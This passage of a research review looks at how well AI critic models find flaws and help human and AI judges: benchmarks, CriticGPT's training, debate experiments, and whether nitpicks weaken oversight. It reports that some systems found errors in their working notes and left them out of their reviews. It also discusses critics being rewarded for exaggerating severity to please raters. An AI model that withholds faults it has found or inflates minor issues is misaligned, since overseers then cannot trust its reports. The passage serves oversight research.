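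Eight current models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. A test that compared only locations would have counted many of these as successes. A developer who acted on such a report might add a pointless check and leave the flaw unfixed.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures the same gap outside security. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Some solutions are correct, and experts marked or described the errors in most of the others. A model first classifies each solution as correct or flawed. For the flawed ones, a judge model then checks whether the first model's answer identifies the same error as the expert's. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025,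 and the best one can differ between columns.

| Material | Correct or flawed? (best F1) | Names the expert's error (best accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 94% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 80% | 69% |
| Problems based on theorems | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 97% | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | – | 40% |

The columns use different measures, so the gap within a row is only a rough guide. Comparing models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at saying what was wrong with them.

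In the last row, which is the hardest case, each argument reached the correct conclusion about whether a program worked, but its reasoning was faulty. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time. Human experts did so 26% of the time, partly because they often disagreed with one another. Recchia and colleagues suggest that faulty reasoning is easier to find when it leads to a wrong answer. A supervisor may also have little reason to look for it when the answer is right.

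### Errors planted in papers

For *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted errors in papers accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. Tying every error to a main claim is a direct way to make the error matter. Other test-makers start from a list of error types, which can produce mistakes that have little to do with the paper's argument.

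Xi and colleagues then had the models look for their own planted errors and threw out the ones the models found. Together with other checks, this removed about 95% of GPT-5's errors and two-thirds of Gemini's. The final test has 713 cases, each a paper with one planted error. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. People checked 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's valid.

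Five models read the finished papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages, the most important first.

| Model | Error in first passage | Error in first three | Error in all ten | Typical number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
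| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5's lead depends largely on how many passages the reader is willing to check. When the first ten passages count, it found almost twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also returned about twice as many passages. When only the first passage counts, all five models score between 5% and 9%. The errors would have made a central claim false, so a model that ranked passages by importance should usually have put them first. But nobody checked the other passages, so some of those ranked above the errors may also have contained real faults.

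A model only had to quote the right passage, without explaining the error. This raises the scores, but the removal of easy errors lowers them. The 39.1% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of fatal errors that GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers.

Models can also find an error and then leave it out of the review. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system reported 27% of the errors. Some of the errors it did not report appeared in its working notes. The AAAI system also left errors it had found out of its reviews.

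### Choosing between two research proposals

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) test whether a model gives a flaw enough weight, whereas the tests above measure whether a critic notices it. They reconstructed experiment plans from published machine-learning papers, and Claude Opus 4.6 made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. For example, the altered plan might give one method more tuning than its rival, or let a model see the test data in advance. The typical plan is about 1,050 words long, and the alteration changes 2% of the text. The test contains 1,858 pairs, excluding those that a group of models found easy.

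A model reads both plans and chooses the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well but declined to answer some questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, though it was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately.

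Models gave many of their wrong answers even though they could identify the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which a model chose correctly with the two plans in one order but preferred the flawed plan when the order changed. In 85.5% of these cases, the reasoning behind the correct choice described the planted flaw and why it mattered.

The reasoning behind wrong choices suggests why. Models criticised both plans without identifying which criticism should decide the choice, or treated a common practice as a sound one. They also rewarded detail. One model's output identified that a plan leaked some of the answers into the experiment, but called disclosing the leak "preferable to an unspecified procedure".

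Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose better on a harder set of 896 pairs when they also received reviews of both plans that sorted criticisms into critical, notable and minor. The experiment can't separate the effect of ranking criticisms by importance, which may help a judge, from the effect of supplying criticisms the judge might not have thought of.

Reviewers don't normally have a nearly identical version without the flaw to compare with. When models instead scored each plan alone from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed version in 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is probably a better guide to how it would screen real proposals.

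Some of the planted flaws weren't serious. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the test is valid, but only 66% for pairs that three strong models all got wrong. In most of the rejected pairs, the checkers saw the altered plan as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. In some, they thought the change was too small to matter. The hardest questions therefore include a fair number where the model may not have been wrong.

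### What the flaw leaves out

Most of these tests have one labelled fault per piece of work, but real work often has several. If a critic misses the labelled bug but reports a worse one, *CR-Bench-v2* counts the report as a valid suggestion, the same as a remark on style. Missing the labelled fault in a single case therefore doesn't prove that a review was poor. The detection rate over many cases is more informative, because a critic that is good at finding serious bugs should also find a good share of the labelled ones.

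Even the labelled bug may not be in the change under review. Git blame finds the last change to a line, which may only have tidied up code that was already wrong. For CRBugBench, Yang, He and colleagues had a model check 1,168 links between bugs and the changes blamed for them, and 37% failed. Pereira and colleagues checked their 174 cases by hand, which should have removed many bad links.

The advantage of natural bugs is that someone ran into them and thought them worth fixing. But the reports and fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. As Teo and colleagues point out, nobody can look up a planted error online, and the person planting it can control its type and severity.

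Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of a paper that describes training and testing a model on separate data. The altered version says that the same data was used for both, but another section still describes the separation. A critic can catch this by noticing that the two passages disagree, without understanding why testing on the training data is a problem. Researchers who had really made this mistake would probably describe it consistently or not mention it.

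It takes work to plant errors that are hard to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first attempt failed because the models found the errors too easily. Making good errors required deleting text as well as changing it. A missing control group or an unreported exclusion leaves no odd sentence in the paper, so it looks more like many real faults.

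Severity labels also need care. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors by how visible they are (subtle, clear or blatant), but a blatant mistake in a citation may matter less than a subtle one in a proof. The labels in *CR-Bench-v2* do describe harm, but Claude Opus 4.5 assigned them. It also chose which bugs to include and wrote the reference descriptions, and one of the judges is from the same model family. If both models overlook or misjudge the same kinds of bugs, those bugs could be missing from the test or mislabeled.

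Even with better labels, a detection rate wouldn't show how much trivia surrounds an important point, because it measures recall and so leaves out everything else the critic wrote. *FLAWS* and CRBugBench count only the first few points, which penalises a critic that lists the flaw late, but a critic that lists it first can still add fifty nitpicks without lowering its score.

Including sound versions of the flawed work helps measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes an unaltered version of every paper, and the security test by Yang and colleagues pairs every flawed change with a repaired one. The judge never credited a model with finding the removed flaw in a repaired change. But a repaired change can contain other faults, and a comment on it can be true but trivial. To find out how many of a critic's other points are nitpicks, someone has to read them and rate their importance,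 as the scientists did for the *Nature*-family papers.

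## Critic models as aids to human and AI judges

A known-flaw test ends once the critic has written its critique. In supervision, a person or another AI model then uses the critique to make a decision, such as which of two answers to reward in training. A critique can report a serious fault and still not help, because the reader may overlook the fault among minor points or not believe the report.

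### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then paid people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by the model's estimate of their helpfulness.

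People helped by a critic model listed about 50% more faults. They also labelled each fault's severity, from minor to critical. The number of faults rose at every level, but minor ones increased the most, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the additions were nitpicks.

Summaries written to mislead are a better test of whether the critiques helped people find faults that mattered. Each contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. People who saw the model's critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. In this experiment, a list with many minor points still helped people find a flaw that mattered. But the list was short, the texts were only a few pages long, and people could take as much time as they needed.

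The critiques also made people harsher. People found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries when working alone and 78% when they had critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no correct rating for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop the summaries deserved and how much came from minor faults that should have made little difference.

### Faults a model detects but doesn't report

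A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without writing a critique that explains why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by choosing between two answers to the same question in two ways:

- **By detection.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
- **By critique.** The model writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether the critique is valid and how severe the fault is, and the answer with the milder fault wins.

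If choosing answers by a model's flaw detection works better than choosing them by its critiques, the model has information about their quality that the critiques don't convey. Nitpicking can widen this gap, because a critique that mentions only a trivial fault makes a badly wrong answer look nearly sound.

For summaries, detection picked better answers than critiques did, by about the same margin for bigger models as for smaller ones. Detection also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions.

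A gap doesn't prove that the model found a fault and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might instead recognise the style of a writer whose summaries were often poor. McAleese and colleagues later trained models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Detection scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what a critic could have reported.

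### How OpenAI built CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, applied the same idea to code. Its developers used human ratings as well as human examples, and the procedure had five steps:

1. **Inserting a bug.** A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as a code reviewer would. An existing critic model gets three attempts to find it. If it succeeds every time, the contractor is supposed to try a trickier bug.
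2. **Comparing critiques.** The contractor sees four critiques of the program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each one from 1 to 7 on missed severe problems, nitpicks and false points, then ranks them overall. The instructions favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoid nitpicks.
3. **Training a reward model.** A second model learns to predict the overall rankings.
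4. **Reinforcement learning.** The critic writes many critiques, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reward model scores highly.
5. **Searching.** For each new program, the critic writes 28 candidate critiques, and the system picks the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

The critic attaches its comments to highlighted passages of the program, so the bonus favours critiques that raise more issues. To produce longer candidates, the system makes the critic start another highlight, samples four continuations of each critique, and keeps the best two to extend in the next round. Four rounds give 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.

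The bonus is the same for a serious bug and an unclear name, so importance affects the choice only through the reward model. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the reward model lowers a critique's score by 0.3 for an added nitpick. The total still rises by 0.2, so the system ranks the version with the nitpick higher. The separate ratings can't prevent this, because the reward model learns only from the overall rankings. How heavily it weighs a missed severe bug relative to a nitpick depends on how contractors balanced the two when they ranked critiques.

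### What CriticGPT added

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were mistakes by ChatGPT that a contractor had already caught. Contractors preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on natural bugs and more than 80% on inserted ones. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average.

These preferences reflect style and other qualities as well as importance. Human reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on a program but made fewer comments than the models, which McAleese and colleagues consider the main reason the humans did worse.

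In the search step, a larger bonus produced more comprehensive critiques, but also more nitpicks and false points. McAleese and colleagues combine nitpicks and false points in a single measure here, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from nitpicks. They also say they don't know what balance between comprehensiveness and these problems would be best for training an AI model.

In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer nitpicks and false points, but still more of both than critiques people wrote alone. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time. The humans apparently helped mainly by removing bad points, which becomes harder when the work is too difficult for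 them to check.

A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

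This comes closer to measuring materiality than a count of correct points does, because a nitpick shouldn't lower a rating much. But the two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% doesn't appear to have been limited to such answers. Persuasive but false criticisms could also have caused some of the low ratings, since nobody had an independent record of the answers' real faults.

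McAleese and colleagues also tried a task with a known right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't significantly help them choose correctly.

The critic in this experiment was an early version without the search step, and it failed to spot the bugs. The researchers also sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but used only one critique per solution. The result shows that people can prefer a critic's reviews on one set of tasks and get no measurable help from a similar critic with a harder decision, but given these limitations, it doesn't show that trivia misled anyone.

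### Removing criticisms as well as adding them

CriticGPT's search mostly controls how many issues a critique raises. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more recent system, EquiReview-R, to improve AI reviews of papers about AI. The system reconsiders each criticism before looking for more.

They define a concern as major if resolving it could change the validity, scope or support of a main claim, the interpretation of a central result, or the credibility of the main evaluation. Judges assess whether a concern is valid before they assess its importance, as in the expert study of *Nature*-family papers.

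For each criticism in an existing review, EquiReview-R records the best evidence on both sides and what would settle the question. It then keeps, narrows or removes the criticism, merges it with another, or marks it as unresolved if the evidence is insufficient. For example, if a reviewer alleges that the authors chose their model using the test data, EquiReview-R checks how the paper describes that choice and may narrow the allegation to a complaint about unclear reporting.

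The system searches for omissions only after that. In one search, it reads the paper without seeing the review, and in the other, it looks for aspects that the revised review doesn't cover. Finally, it decides whether to stop, continue, or defer to someone with the missing information or expertise.

The evaluation covered 271 papers that had not been used to develop the method. The starting reviews came from E3, an earlier AI reviewer. A second version of E3 received about as much computation as EquiReview-R, but used it to look for more criticisms instead of revising the existing ones.

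| System | Papers with a major omission | Papers with a major criticism to remove or narrow | Criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with equal computation | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

EquiReview-R nearly halved the share of papers with an unjustified or exaggerated major criticism. The equal-computation version shows that extra computation alone didn't produce this improvement. Without the revision step, the share rose back to 14.2%. The difference in omissions is less certain, because the main test checked only that EquiReview-R wasn't appreciably worse than E3.

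A reviewer could also avoid unjustified criticisms by criticising less. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical papers, one with an inserted fault and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the faults and falsely criticised 3.3% of the sound versions. With equal computation, E3 found 96.7% of the faults but falsely criticised 10.8% of the sound versions.

The two main measures count only major concerns, so a review could score perfectly on both and still contain a dozen nitpicks. The results are therefore better evidence about exaggerated criticism than about trivia. All the judges were OpenAI models from one family, and their agreement was 0.74 on whether a concern was valid but only 0.52 on how important it was. No editor used the reviews to decide anything, so the study doesn't show whether the shorter reviews would lead to better decisions.

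### How a critique changes an AI judge's verdict

Debate is a proposed oversight method in which AI models argue in front of a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which one model writes an answer and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge sees only the answer and its defence.

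The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract logic puzzles. The table gives the change in the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. It also shows, based on a review of transcripts, how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
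|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

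Where debate helped, the critic's first message provided almost all the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The critic also made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers, which is valuable in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues measured whether verdicts were correct, not whether the critic's points were important. In their tasks, a fault matters if it makes a program fail a test or makes a puzzle solution wrong. The critic has to say whether the answer is correct, so one that found only an unclear variable name would presumably have to judge the program correct. Most reviews of code and papers don't require the critic to draw such a conclusion from its points.

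The judges that benefited also scored within three points of the critic's own F1. They might have done nearly as well with the critic's verdict alone, in which case the importance of the individual criticisms would hardly have mattered. The experiment had no verdict-only condition to test this.

### How people check an AI's answer

People have their own difficulties in using AI help to check an AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that the answer was usually but not always right (it was right on 75% of the questions). They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes.

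Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. The model labelled each question as high, medium or low priority and explained why. For a translation of "I could do nothing but cry", the high-priority questions were about the meanings of the two Lojban words that differed between the options. A low-priority question was whether any idioms might affect the translation.

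The lists didn't improve accuracy. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who had no AI help were also right 73% of the time. In the first of two waves of participants, the lists reduced accuracy slightly but significantly. This effect disappeared in the second wave, when participants received a bonus for each correct answer.

This study comes closer to measuring importance than the debate study does. Experts judged whether each question on the lists was likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. They considered only half of the high-priority questions and about 40% of all questions useful. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one of the six questions on the list seemed useful, but often fewer than half did. People with the lists were still no better at recognising wrong answers.

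One would expect this result if less useful questions distracted people from the useful ones, and Recchia and colleagues mention divided attention as a possible cause. But they also suggest that the questions may have been too weak or the subjects too specialised. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't compare lists with different shares of useful questions. In addition, the lists contained questions to research rather than criticisms of the answer.

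An earlier experiment with 192 people was more encouraging. Half read AI arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they were right more often than the other half when the model was wrong. Seeing a case against the model's answer may have helped more than receiving a list of things to check, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

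### Does trivia weaken oversight?

The case against trivial criticism can be set out as a series of claims:

1. AI critics make many correct points that don't matter.
2. These points use up attention that the judge needs for serious faults.
3. A list of small criticisms makes the work seem thoroughly checked.
4. If raters reward such lists, training produces critics that please raters or make small problems sound serious.
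5. Judges therefore make worse decisions, and AI models trained on those decisions get worse.

There is plenty of evidence that AI critics produce trivia, including expert ratings of paper reviews and complaints from developers. The evidence for the other claims is weaker.

In the most relevant experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI review as a starting point. Those with an AI review concentrated on the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more low-severity problems than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones.

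This supports the idea that critiques redirect attention, and here people gained only minor findings from it. But the argument also depends on people having found fewer serious problems, which the study didn't report. The misleading summaries also show that a list with many minor points can help people find a hard-to-spot flaw. Trivia probably does more harm when the list is long, time is short and the critic has missed the serious fault.

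Readers may also stop paying attention to the critic, which is why OpenAI accepted more missed bugs in its later code reviewer. That choice reflects experience with a widely used tool, not a measurement of how noise affects people's decisions.

Accurate nitpicks could give judges false assurance about an answer. The freelancers' research offers some indirect support for this, since it made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any of the answer's claims may have made people trust its conclusion. The effect may not carry over to nitpicks, because the freelancers were confirming claims in the answer's favour, whereas nitpicks are criticisms.

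Minor criticisms may also have the opposite effect, leading judges to mark good work down for many small faults. In the summary experiment, people who saw critiques gave lower ratings, although the largest increase was in the number of minor faults they found. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to avoid trivial faults, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities.

Reliance on the critic is a related risk. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Maja Trębacz reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive, but warned that developers may rely on it too much. Positive reactions wouldn't reveal that problem, because a developer who trusts the tool too much is likely to be pleased with it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original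 ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made their ratings more alike, but a single paper is very little evidence, and the study didn't vary the importance of the issues the critique raised.

CriticGPT shows that what a critic reports depends on the faults it was trained on. After reinforcement learning, it left out several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The contractors who rated critiques had instructions to mark nitpicks down, and CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and false points than ChatGPT. It still overstated the severity of some problems, but McAleese and colleagues didn't measure whether training had made this more or less common.

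Other rewards give critics less reason to be selective. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares several, including one that gives 1 if the revised answer is better than the original, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. Fixing a minor flaw can therefore earn as much as fixing a fatal one, provided the judge notices the improvement. Another reward averages six ratings of the critique, only one of which is for importance, so a critique rated zero for importance could still earn five-sixths of the maximum with perfect ratings on the other five.

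*Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewards based only on the revised answer were not enough to train a good critic for school mathematics problems. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with models that critique two answers and then choose one. Guessing gives the right choice half the time, so training that rewards only the choice can reward a critique that had nothing to do with the answers' merits.

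Their solution is to learn from human critiques which key points a good critique should cover. A second model lists these points for each pair of answers and counts how many the critique covers correctly (m), leaves out or covers incompletely (u), and gets wrong (e):

key-point score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The critic earns this score as an extra reward when it also chooses the right answer. The method improved results on seven benchmarks, which suggests that rewarding critics for covering the right points can lead to better verdicts. But the formula weights all key points equally and ignores anything that isn't on the list. A critique that covers four of five key points scores 8/9, even if it also includes twenty nitpicks.

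None of these studies shows that rewarding trivia makes critics exaggerate severity, but it is plausible. A critic could get a higher reward by making a small problem sound serious whenever the rater can't tell that it is minor.

**Worse decisions and worse models.** Nobody has tested the last claim. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would be to collect a separate set of training data for each balance between coverage and false points and compare the resulting models, but they considered this too expensive. They also warn that critics might introduce consistent new biases into human ratings, which could make the trained model worse even if the raters catch more bugs.

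### An experiment that would test the argument

A cheaper experiment could at least test how trivia affects a single decision. It would vary the importance of the points in a critique while keeping every point correct and every critique the same length. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) also changes one property at a time, though not importance. It uses language models to make human critiques of video captions less accurate, less complete or less constructive.

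Programs would be suitable material because hidden tests can show which ones work. Half of the programs would have one serious fault that makes them fail the tests, and the other half would pass. All of them would also have several minor faults, such as unclear names, that don't affect what the program does. The judge would decide whether each program is fit to release.

Comparing a critique that includes the serious fault with one of equal length that contains only nitpicks would measure how much a material point helps. The result would be unsurprising, because the first critique gives the judge the answer. To test whether the nitpicks themselves do harm, the experiment also needs versions that replace them with neutral text, such as an accurate description of what the program does.

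| Text shown to the judge | Faulty programs | Sound programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description only | yes | yes |
| Nitpicks only | yes | yes |
| Serious fault and neutral description | yes | no |
| Serious fault and nitpicks | yes | no |

If judges accept more faulty programs after reading only nitpicks than after reading only the description, nitpicks make them worse at finding faults the critic missed. If they do worse when the serious fault is presented with nitpicks than with the description, nitpicks make a serious point easier to overlook. On sound programs, comparing nitpicks with the description would show whether nitpicks lead judges to reject good work.

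Recording judges' confidence and the time they spend on each line, as well as their decisions, would help explain any harm from trivia. If trivia uses up attention, judges should spend less time on the faulty lines, and the harm should shrink when they have no time limit. If trivia falsely reassures judges, those who read only nitpicks should be more confident when they accept a faulty program. The critiques should omit severity labels and mention the serious fault at a random position, since labels and position could each affect how easily judges notice it.

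The experiment would have to be fairly large. If judges catch the serious fault 50% of the time with the neutral description and 40% with nitpicks, it would need about 385 independent decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The six combinations in the table would require about 2,300 decisions, or nearly 800 hours at 20 minutes each. AI judges would be much cheaper and could use the same materials, but they might not lose attention or gain confidence for the same reasons as people.

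Keeping every point correct would also limit what the results apply to. Judges might learn to trust the critic and stop checking its claims, which would be unsafe with a critic that makes false points. A second experiment could add false points at a known rate.

Testing the claim about training would require two critics built from the same model and given the same length limit. One would earn a reward for each correct point, and the other only for points that affect whether the program should be released. Independent experts could then measure how often each critic exaggerates how serious a problem is, and new judges could use the critiques to decide which programs to release.
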